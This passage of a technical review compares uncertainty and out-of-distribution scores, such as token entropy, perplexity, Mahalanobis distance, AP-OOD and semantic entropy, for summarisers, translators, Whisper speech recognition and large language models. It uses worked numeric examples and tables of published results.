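| Debates | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.71 / 0.99 | – | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.17 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 | – | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The summariser trained on film reviews usually had higher uncertainty on film reviews than on unfamiliar text. The other three models also had higher uncertainty on film reviews than on their own training genre. Film reviews therefore produced high entropy in all four models, whether or not the model was trained on them.

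A likely reason is data uncertainty, since there are many ways to sum up what critics thought of a film. A small training set alone doesn't explain the result, because the debate model had even fewer training examples and still had higher entropy on unfamiliar text. So whether high or low entropy is abnormal can depend on how open-ended the operator's normal inputs are, even when the model isn't copying anything.

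Copying did matter in translation. Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted mBART, a multilingual model, to translate English into German and into Russian. The table again gives AUROC.

| Model and detector | Shuffled English | French | Speech transcripts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, average entropy | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| English–German, sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
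| English–German, Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| English–Russian, average entropy | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| English–Russian, sequence probability | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| English–Russian, Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The English–German model copied French input, as Malinin and Gales's models did, and entropy's AUROC was nearly the same as theirs. The model also copied some shuffled English, which may be why entropy was at chance on that set but not in their experiment.

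For the English–Russian model, both scores based on output probabilities beat the Mahalanobis distance on three of the four sets. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the density-based methods slightly worse in two of these cases, but on French the gap is 0.13 (0.74 against 0.87). Russian uses a different alphabet, so copied text would not resemble the translations in the training data, which may have made the model less likely to copy.

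The Mahalanobis distance also took little extra computing time. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that it added 18–20% to a single model's running time in the English–German experiment, while an ensemble took about eleven times as long as one model.

### How averaging embeddings can hide an anomaly

The Mahalanobis distance also relies on an average over tokens, but it averages vectors, which can cancel each other out completely. Average token entropy averages numbers that are never negative, so one token's entropy cannot cancel another's.

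*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. In normal texts, one token's embedding is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) in both cases, so no distance between the averages can separate the groups, even though no individual OOD token resembles a normal one.

AP-OOD replaces the equal weights with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. For a learned vector w and a token embedding z, the token's weight is proportional to exp(β z·w), where β controls how unequal the weights are. The method takes the weighted average of z·w over the text, computes the same average over all tokens of the training texts, and squares the difference. It repeats this for many vectors w and adds up the squares.

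With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a normal text have z·w values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a value of 0, so their average is 0. If all training texts look like the normal one, the squared difference from the training average is 0 for a normal text and 3.7 for an OOD one. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight and both averages are 0. The method can then reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance if it uses as many vectors as the embedding has dimensions and the texts are of equal length.

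Hofmann and colleagues learned the vectors from 100,000 training texts, without using OOD examples or changing the language model. Training makes the distances of normal texts small, and a penalty prevents it from achieving this by shrinking every w to zero. The method can also use OOD examples, and adding more of them raised its AUROC.

They repeated most of Ren and colleagues' summarisation and translation tests and added average token entropy as a baseline. Their threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass, so their "FPR95" is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, unlike the false positive rates in earlier sections. The table converts it to the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches at the same threshold, where it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs.

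| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail: AUROC / caught | Four summarisation sets: AUROC / caught | Eight translation sets: AUROC / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 / 22% | 0.638 / 37% | 0.723 / 23% |
| Average token entropy | 0.598 / 21% | 0.793 / 44% | 0.691 / 22% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.690 / 8% | 0.884 / 60% | 0.710 / 20% |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.627 / 11% | 0.860 / 58% | 0.715 / 16% |
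| AP-OOD, input | 0.975 / 87% | 0.989 / 95% | 0.748 / 25% |
| AP-OOD, output | 0.935 / 70% | 0.964 / 84% | 0.774 / 30% |

In summarisation, entropy was clearly better than perplexity, and AP-OOD was far better than both.

Perplexity was usually lower for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC articles (AUROC 0.417), yet 22% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles were above a level that only 5% of BBC articles exceed. The other 78% must therefore have had, on average, a higher perplexity than only about a quarter of the BBC articles. So unfamiliar news made some summaries unusually uncertain and many others unusually certain, a pattern that a two-sided test might detect.

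The differences between detectors were much smaller in translation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to data uncertainty. A source sentence limits how its translation can be worded, whereas an article has many good summaries, so uncertainty should be a clearer signal in translation. Their averages only partly fit this explanation. Perplexity did better in translation than in summarisation, but entropy did worse, and the gap narrowed largely because the AUROC of the embedding methods fell.

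The perplexity results in translation also depend heavily on the model. On computing texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 for Ren and colleagues and 0.913 for Hofmann and colleagues. On film subtitles, the figures were 0.359 and 0.913. Both groups trained the same type of model on the same English–French data, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. It is unclear whether this caused the difference. The Mahalanobis distance between input embeddings varied less, with AUROCs of 0.828 and 0.933 on computing texts and 0.900 and 0.873 on subtitles. After retraining a model, even on the same data, an operator would need to check again whether higher perplexity indicates out-of-distribution text.

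### Selective generation

Blocking every unfamiliar text would also block many good summaries. Ren and colleagues therefore studied selective generation, in which the system abstains unless its output is likely to be good. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources. On a scale where 1 is the best possible rating, the average was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for chats. The summariser did nearly as well on other publishers' news as on news from the BBC, its training source, although the best detectors could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

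Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score predicts the ratings. If no values are tied, τ is the share of pairs of summaries that the score ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly. In the table, positive values mean that summaries with lower anomaly scores tended to get better ratings.

| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All four together |
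|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and relative Mahalanobis combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With 100 summaries per source, values within about 0.13 of zero could easily be due to chance. Even so, of the two measures, only perplexity predicted quality on BBC articles, and only the relative distance did on chats.

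The classifier detected unfamiliar news best but predicted summary quality worst across all four sources. It scored other publishers' news about the same as chats, although the news summaries were far better. The relative distance placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and the far-OOD texts, matching the order of the quality ratings.

Ren and colleagues combine perplexity with the relative distance by converting each to a percentile rank among all the inputs and adding the two ranks. A BBC article at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 10th for distance gets 90, while a chat at the 40th and 95th gets 135, so the system would abstain on the chat first. Computing this sum requires no quality ratings. A linear regression did about equally well (0.422 across all sources), but training it requires reference summaries for some of the inputs.

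Some of the CNN and Daily Mail articles with the worst combined scores were ones that the model had summarised as "All images are copyrighted". Ren and colleagues made the system abstain on more and more inputs, starting with the worst-scoring, and this removed Reddit stories and chats first. Almost all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles remained until the system was abstaining on 30% of inputs.

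In translation, the distance helped mainly by identifying which sources the model translated badly. Within each of the ten test sets, perplexity predicted quality better than the relative distance of the input. Across all ten, τ was 0.286 for perplexity, 0.195 for the distance and 0.361 for the two combined. Used alone, the distance was a better filter than perplexity only when the system abstained on more than 65% of inputs, which few translation services could accept.

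### When the cheaper score is enough

The scores differ in the access and data they require:

| Score | Access to the model | Stored or additional data |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each token written | Normal inputs for the threshold |
| Average token entropy | Full next-token distributions | Normal inputs for the threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | Mean and covariance of training embeddings |
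| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states | The same, plus a mean and covariance from a broad background collection |
| AP-OOD | Hidden states of every token | Learned vectors, from a short training run on normal texts |

Storage is rarely an obstacle, because the operator can discard the reference set after computing its mean and covariance. The covariance matrix for the 512-dimensional embeddings of Ren and colleagues' translation model has about 262,000 entries, a small fraction of the size of a RAINPROOF reference set.

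Finding suitable reference data can be harder. A summariser trained on BBC articles has a clear training distribution. For large language models, Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data are often proprietary and that several phases of training make it unclear what counts as in-distribution. They tested AP-OOD on a small general-purpose language model, Pythia-160M, but left large ones to future work.

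Perplexity is enough to filter out bad outputs when the inputs stay close to the training data, since the relative distance added nothing on BBC articles. Output probabilities can also be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs to translation models that don't copy, such as the English–Russian model. Darrin and colleagues' averaged divergence also did better than the Mahalanobis distance on the language shifts in RAINPROOF.

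When a summariser receives texts of a different genre, the choice between average token entropy and the Mahalanobis distance between input embeddings depends on how many misses the operator can accept. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, at a 5% false alarm rate, entropy caught 70% of Reddit stories and 49% of chats, while the Mahalanobis distance caught at least 97% of both. Neither score detects news from another publisher well enough, so the operator needs AP-OOD or one of the detectors that use background data.

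## Whisper: an average log-probability threshold in speech recognition

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, computes the average log-probability of each passage it transcribes and redoes the transcription if the value is too low. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). It is still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version.

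Whisper has particular trouble with silence, music and background noise. The correct transcript is empty, but the model often writes a fluent sentence such as "Thank you for watching". Radford and colleagues included some audio without speech in the training data and trained the model to mark it with a special no-speech token, so these inputs aren't strictly out-of-distribution. An operator still wants a warning, because a reader of the transcript can't tell that nobody spoke.

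### The decoding rule

Whisper processes a recording in windows of up to 30 seconds. The thresholds below come from Radford and colleagues and match the defaults in Mintlify's documentation of Whisper's transcription function.

1. Transcribe the window at temperature 0.
2. Average the log-probabilities of the tokens produced. The attempt fails if the average is below −1.
3. Compress the text. The attempt also fails if the text is more than 2.4 times as long as its compressed version.
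4. If the no-speech token has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, treat the window as silent and write nothing.
5. After any other failure, transcribe the window again at temperature 0.2, then 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, until an attempt passes or the temperatures run out.

Radford and colleagues used beam search with five beams at temperature 0, but the transcription function uses greedy decoding by default.

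The average in step 2 is the length-normalised log-likelihood, which is the negative of the mean surprisal. A value of −1 means that the produced tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.37. The sample response in OpenAI's API reference page *Create transcription* shows an average of −0.286 for a sentence about a beach, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

Whisper's average uses only the probabilities of the tokens produced, so it is not an average token entropy. The two averages performed almost equally well in Malinin and Gales's LibriSpeech experiments, though those didn't include silence or music.

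Radford and colleagues found that the no-speech probability alone was not reliable enough to identify silence, so they combined it with the average log-probability. Even when the no-speech probability is high, Whisper keeps a window's text if the average is above the threshold and the text isn't too repetitive.

### Why a repeated phrase passes the first check

A repetition loop makes each next token nearly certain, so a long loop has a high average log-probability even if it began with a poor guess. The table's log-probabilities and no-speech probabilities are invented. Its compression ratios come from compressing the texts with zlib, the library named in Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition*.

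| Transcript | Average log-probability | Compression ratio | No-speech probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meeting starts at nine on Monday." | −0.30 | 0.8 | 0.02 | Kept |
| "Thank you for watching.", once | −2.00 | 0.7 | 0.90 | Treated as silence |
| The same phrase, 20 times | −0.12 | 13.3 | 0.90 | Retried |
| "Thank you for watching.", once, more probable | −0.60 | 0.7 | 0.90 | Kept |

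Suppose each copy of the phrase has five tokens. In the third row, the first copy averages −2 per token, as in the second row, and the remaining 95 tokens have a log-probability of −0.02 each. The total is −10 − 1.9 = −11.9, which averages about −0.12 over 100 tokens. The loop easily passes the first check, although its first copy alone would have failed. It fails the second check because a compressor can store the phrase once and then refer back to it.

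Four copies of this phrase have a compression ratio of 2.8, which exceeds the threshold of 2.4, while three copies reach only 2.1. A single invented sentence doesn't compress at all, so the check doesn't help in the fourth row. The check also can't distinguish a loop from a speaker or singer who really repeats a line.

The compression check catches some of the failures that a lower limit on entropy would catch. Unlike such a limit, it doesn't reject clear speech merely because the model's predictions have low entropy.

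Retrying at a higher temperature adds randomness, which can break the loop. The GDELT Project's *experiments with whisper asr model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* quotes Whisper's creators as saying that output at the last temperature is less likely to be a loop but also less likely to be correct.

OpenAI's code once handled the third row wrongly. A change to the code, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, skipped the retries for windows that looked silent, because the no-speech probability doesn't depend on sampling. Some of these windows had failed only the compression check, and OpenAI's *Bugfix* explains that a later step did not count them as silent. Repetitive text generated over silence could therefore escape both the retry and deletion. The fix skips retries only for silent-looking windows that fail the log-probability check.

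### Invented text next to real speech

All the checks apply to a whole window, and speakers often pause mid-window. Suppose a window contains 40 tokens of real speech with a log-probability of −0.2 each, followed by a pause during which Whisper outputs six tokens that match no speech, at −2 each. The average is (−8 − 12) / 46 = −0.43, well above the threshold. The no-speech probability should be low because the window contains speech, and six extra tokens hardly affect the compression ratio.

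The transcription function has a setting for this case that is off by default. When this setting and word timestamps are both on, the function looks for words of odd duration or low probability and skips long silences around a suspected hallucination.

Zolkepli summarises a study by Koenecke and colleagues (2024), who ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. AphasiaBank is a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained hallucinations, which were whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or about 50, were harmful, for example because they described violence or falsely implied authority. Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

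### What the heuristics contributed

Radford and colleagues measured word error rates on seven sets of long recordings as they added their decoding heuristics one at a time. The table shows three of the sets and the average over all seven. TED-LIUM3 contains TED talks, Meanwhile contains segments from a late-night television show, and CORAAL contains interviews with speakers of African American English.

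| Heuristics so far | TED-LIUM3 | Meanwhile | CORAAL | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 3.95% | 5.16% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| + beam search | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| + retries at higher temperature | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| + silence rule | 3.56% | 4.61% | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| + text of the previous window as context | 3.42% | 6.16% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
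| + limit on the first timestamp | 3.51% | 5.26% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

The row for retries is identical to the beam-search row on all seven sets. Either the retries changed no result enough to show, or the row contains a copying error. A copying error seems more likely, because resampling even a few windows should have changed some digit, and elsewhere in the paper Radford and colleagues call temperature scheduling crucial for long audio. Either way, the table provides no evidence that retrying after a low average log-probability improves transcripts.

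The silence rule, which combines the average log-probability with the no-speech probability, has better support. It lowered the error rate on six of the seven sets and raised it by 0.03 points on the seventh. This result applies to recordings that consist mostly of speech. Radford and colleagues describe the whole set of heuristics as a workaround, and they list complete hallucination among the errors that remain.

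### How often Whisper writes over non-speech audio

Zolkepli tested several versions of Whisper on clips without speech, using greedy decoding and no retries, so the results describe the model without its full decoding rule. The table gives the share of clips for which each version output words.

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence with faint room noise | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
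| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

If a lone full stop counts as output, all three versions produced output on every clip. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) uses this stricter definition and counts any non-empty transcript of non-speech audio as a hallucination.

Other groups report different rates for large-v3. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 40.3%. The studies used different sounds, and the earlier work also found that the rate varies with clip length, so these figures don't show whether one group's decoding settings were better than another's.

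The problem isn't unique to Whisper. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files.

Many of the invented sentences are stock phrases. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases in 100 languages that Whisper is known to hallucinate. On real recordings in which a separate detector had found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched one of these phrases. Like "All images are copyrighted" in the summarisation experiments, such a phrase may be easy to predict once the model has started it, which would give it a high average log-probability.

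Deleting known phrases is safe only when the operator knows the audio contains no speech, because people do say "Thank you for watching". About 18% to 22% of outputs from large-v3 and turbo on speech clips from the same source also matched the list.

### Whether the average separates hallucinations from good transcripts

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*. They used 3,611 large-v3 transcripts of company earnings calls, in which human annotators had marked any hallucinations. About 24% of the transcripts contained one. They trained a logistic regression classifier on Whisper's average log-probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability.

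The classifier reached an F1 score of 23.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated transcripts that the classifier flags). If 24% of the test transcripts contained hallucinations, flagging every transcript would score about 39%. The paper's other results imply a lower rate in the test set, roughly 15% to 18%, but flagging every transcript would still score between 26% and 30%.

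This is a poor result for all three values together, but the average may still carry information. F1 depends on the classifier's decision threshold, and logistic regression often flags too few cases when the positive class is rare. Jasiński and colleagues don't report an AUROC for these values.

They also tested real speech, where Whisper may be uncertain because of an accent, a bad line or an unusual name. They conclude that Whisper's own values can't distinguish hallucinations from a general decline in audio quality. The average log-probability might detect hallucinations better on silence, which contains no difficult speech to confuse with them, but neither this experiment nor Zolkepli's measures that.

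The model's hidden states were more informative. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network on the decoder's hidden states over the whole transcript. It reached an F1 of 62.1% and an AUROC of 0.85 on the test set without needing a correct transcript for comparison. Almost all the hallucinations that it and two text-based detectors missed were single words such as "was" or "The". An average over the transcript would probably miss them too.

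Aparin and colleagues found that activations in the encoder, the part of Whisper that processes the sound, also separate hallucinations from other outputs. By changing these activations while Whisper was running, they cut large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

### Versions without the checks

Some software runs Whisper's model without its decoding rule, so operators who switch to it lose that protection. Zolkepli reports that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, does not offer the log-probability, compression or no-speech thresholds.

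The same threshold can also have different effects in different programs. The example settings on Hugging Face's model page for *whisper large v3 turbo* keep the limits of −1 and 0.6 but set the compression limit at 1.35, because Hugging Face's software compresses the sequence of tokens instead of the text. Using the usual limit of 2.4 there would let more repetition through.

Further training can reduce the need for thresholds, but a model that writes less text for noise may also write less for speech. Mesolitica, a Malaysian company, trained a version of turbo with added non-speech audio. This version wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it correctly transcribed 41.1% of phrases from the hallucination list when a synthetic voice spoke them, compared with 68.0% for the original turbo.

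Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on non-speech audio and spoken versions of the listed phrases. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. On real recordings without speech, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

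## Wrong answers from large language models, and what the average hides

Chatbot users usually care more about whether an answer is wrong than about whether their question resembles the training data. A model can get a date wrong even when the question is ordinary, and it is often unclear which questions count as unfamiliar to a large language model. Most work on average token entropy in these models therefore uses it to predict wrong or low-quality answers.

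This use began in machine translation. In *LM-Polygraph*, Fadeeva and colleagues (2023) credit mean token entropy to Fomicheva and colleagues (2020), who estimated the quality of translations without a human reference translation. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied hallucinated translations, which have little to do with the source sentence. They found that length-normalised log-likelihood detected these better than the other scores that need no reference.

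### Measuring how well a score predicts bad answers

The LM-Polygraph benchmarks use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as an operator rejects the most uncertain answers first.

Suppose a model answers five questions, three of them correctly. The average quality is 0.6, and rejecting answers at random keeps it at 0.6 on average. A perfect uncertainty score would reject the two wrong answers first, so the averages after zero to four rejections would be 0.6, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. If ranking by entropy instead rejects a wrong answer, a correct one, the other wrong one and then another correct one, the averages are 0.6, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The gains over random rejection add up to 1.35 for the perfect score and 1.02 for entropy. The PRR is the ratio of the second total to the first, which is 0.75. A PRR of 0 means the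 score does no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it does worse. Unlike AUROC, the PRR doesn't require a cut-off between good and bad answers, so it also works for translations and summaries.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, on six datasets. They measured output quality with ROUGE-L, which counts the words an output shares with a reference in the same order. The table gives the PRR for Vicuna first and LLaMA-2 second. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole output, not divided by its length.

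| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| News summaries | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.03 / −0.02 |
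| bAbI questions | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.31 |
| German–English translation | 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.40 | −0.02 / −0.07 |
| French–English translation | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.25 / 0.39 | −0.02 / −0.14 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which detected unfamiliar genres almost perfectly in summarisation, was nearly useless here on every task except bAbI. The benchmark's test inputs come from the same datasets as its training examples, so distance from the training data is a weak indicator of which answers are bad.

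Mean token entropy was the best score for Vicuna's translations and one of the worst for its CoQA answers. Answer length may explain the CoQA result. The reference answers are only a few words long, so a correct answer with an explanation attached gets a low ROUGE-L score. Sequence probability falls with every added token, so it partly measures length, which helps it predict these low scores. Mean token entropy loses that advantage because it is divided by length.

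The ranking also depends on the quality measure. On LLaMA-2's German translations, sequence probability and mean token entropy are almost tied under ROUGE-L, but sequence probability leads 0.64 to 0.42 under BERTScore.

### Results by length of answer

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, extended the comparison to seven tasks: three sets of factual or reading questions, school mathematics problems, news summaries, and translation from French and German. The models were Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, both without instruction tuning. For most tasks, they replaced ROUGE-L with scores from trained models, mainly AlignScore, which checks whether an output supports the reference answer, so a correct answer with extra explanation still scores high.

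The next table gives the PRR by length of output, combining all tasks and both models.

| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Rényi divergence | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.54 | −0.31 |
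| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | −0.15 | 0.23 |

Perplexity beats mean token entropy at every length, which agrees with Malinin and Gales's finding that surprisal is better at detecting bad outputs. Both scores lose most of their value on long outputs, while semantic entropy stays useful until the last row. But the short rows also mostly contain different tasks from the long ones, because the reference answers average three or four tokens for the question sets, about 30 for summaries and translations, and 129 for mathematics.

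The two RAINPROOF scores did badly, which may be partly because LM-Polygraph's RenyiNeg has the wrong sign. On outputs of 7 to 24 characters, the Rényi score has a PRR of −0.54, compared with +0.54 for mean token entropy, and a ranking this much worse than random usually becomes useful when reversed. But reversing the Rényi score would make it worse on the next two rows, so the sign can't explain all of the poor results.

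If Vashurin and colleagues ranked both models' outputs together, vocabulary size would also have affected the result, because RenyiNeg includes a constant that depends on it. Darrin and colleagues also chose the order and temperature of their score to detect unfamiliar inputs to much smaller models.

### Many phrasings of one answer

Vashurin and colleagues point out that a model's token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. The second kind is a form of data uncertainty, and it doesn't matter to a user who only wants a true answer.

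Suppose someone asks a model where Marie Curie was born. It starts its answer with "Warsaw" in 40% of samples, "She" in 30% and "In" in 30%, and every version goes on to name Warsaw. The first token has an entropy of 1.09 nats. When asked when she won her prize in chemistry, the same model gives only a year, 1903 or 1911, with equal probability. If each year is one token, the entropy is 0.69 nats. Token entropy is higher for the question the model always answers correctly than for the one where it is guessing.

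Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by grouping answers according to meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use a second model to test whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other.
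3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or simply count them.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

All the answers about Warsaw fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. The two years form two equal groups with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the guess now has the higher score.

The extra computing is considerable. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it at S sampled answers plus S² entailment comparisons. They use 32 samples, so each question requires about a thousand comparisons.

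Sampling in advance reduces the compute needed for each new question to one pass. The operator samples answers to a set of training questions and trains a small model to predict the uncertainty from the large model's hidden states. Phillips and colleagues compared several such methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from which they used only the open-ended ones.

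| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Work for each new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 answers, about 1,000 comparisons |
| Small model trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 | One pass |
| Small model trained on correct and wrong answers | 0.771 | 0.679 | One pass |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 | One pass |

Semantic entropy was best at detecting wrong answers to trivia questions, but a small model trained on labelled answers was slightly better on the exam questions, which require more reasoning. Semantic Self-Distillation, the method Phillips and colleagues propose, was the weakest of the four detectors, but it predicts a distribution of possible meanings, which has other uses, such as choosing between multiple-choice options.

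Claim-conditioned probability accounts for differences in wording without sampling whole answers. It replaces individual tokens with other likely ones and checks whether the meaning changes. In Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, its PRR was 0.50 on outputs of 139 to 210 characters, compared with 0.22 for mean token entropy and 0.68 for semantic entropy.

### A wrong detail in a long answer

Averaging can hide high entropy in the few tokens that are wrong, and varied wording can raise the entropy of a correct answer. Suppose a 100-token answer gives a wrong date. The two date tokens have an entropy of 3.0 nats each and the other 98 have 0.2 nats each, so the average is (98 × 0.2 + 2 × 3.0) / 100 = 0.256 nats. A correct answer of the same length gets a higher score if every token has an entropy of 0.3 nats because the model could have phrased each sentence in several ways.

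An operator can reduce this effect by scoring each claim separately. If the wrong date belongs to a claim of ten tokens, the average over that claim is (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 3.0) / 10 = 0.76 nats. Vashurin and colleagues include claim-level scoring in their benchmark. They use GPT-4 to label the claims in biographies that other models wrote, then test how well uncertainty picks out the unsupported ones. The method requires software to split the text into claims and match each claim to its tokens. Semantic entropy is hard to apply here because another sampled biography may not contain the same claim.

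The maximum token entropy avoids dilution, since it is 3.0 for the answer with the wrong date. But harmless tokens can also have high entropy, for example at the start of a sentence, and a longer answer has more of them. Suppose one harmless token in a hundred exceeds 3 nats, independently of the others. A correct answer then has a 10% chance of containing at least one such token if it is ten tokens long, and a 63% chance if it is 100 tokens long. A fixed threshold on the maximum would therefore flag most long answers.

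### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and the maximum. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) uses a reference set of token entropies:

1. Generate answers to a set of calibration questions and discard those that a person or another model judges to be hallucinated.
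2. Pool the token entropies of all remaining answers. Let F(z) be the share of these tokens with an entropy of at most z.
3. For a new answer, compute the mean token entropy and the maximum token entropy.
4. The score is √(F(mean) × F(maximum)). Flag the answer if this is above a threshold.

An unsupervised version keeps all the calibration answers, so it needs no labels. The next table compares two ten-token answers, using invented values of F.

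| Answer | Mean | Maximum | F(mean) | F(maximum) | CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tokens at 0.1 nats, one at 3.0 | 0.39 | 3.0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Moderate entropy throughout | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The mean alone ranks the second answer as more suspicious, and CES ranks the first.

The maximum has less influence on long answers. If the token scores in an answer are independent draws from the reference distribution, the largest of five has an even chance of exceeding the 87th percentile, and the largest of 100 has the same chance of exceeding the 99.3rd. Almost every long answer therefore has an F(maximum) close to 1, so CES ranks long answers nearly as the mean does. CES helps least in answers like the one with the wrong date, where dilution is worst.

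#### How much it improves on the average

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering benchmarks, with 500 answers for each of the 80 pairs of model and benchmark. The models included Llama, Mistral and Falcon models with up to 13 billion parameters and four GPT models available through OpenAI's interface. GPT-4.1-nano judged which answers were hallucinated.

The next table shows their AUROCs for two of the models, averaged over the eight benchmarks. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy, but it uses degrees of similarity between sampled answers instead of sorting them into separate groups.

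| Score | Answers generated | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, unsupervised | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Length-normalised entropy | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

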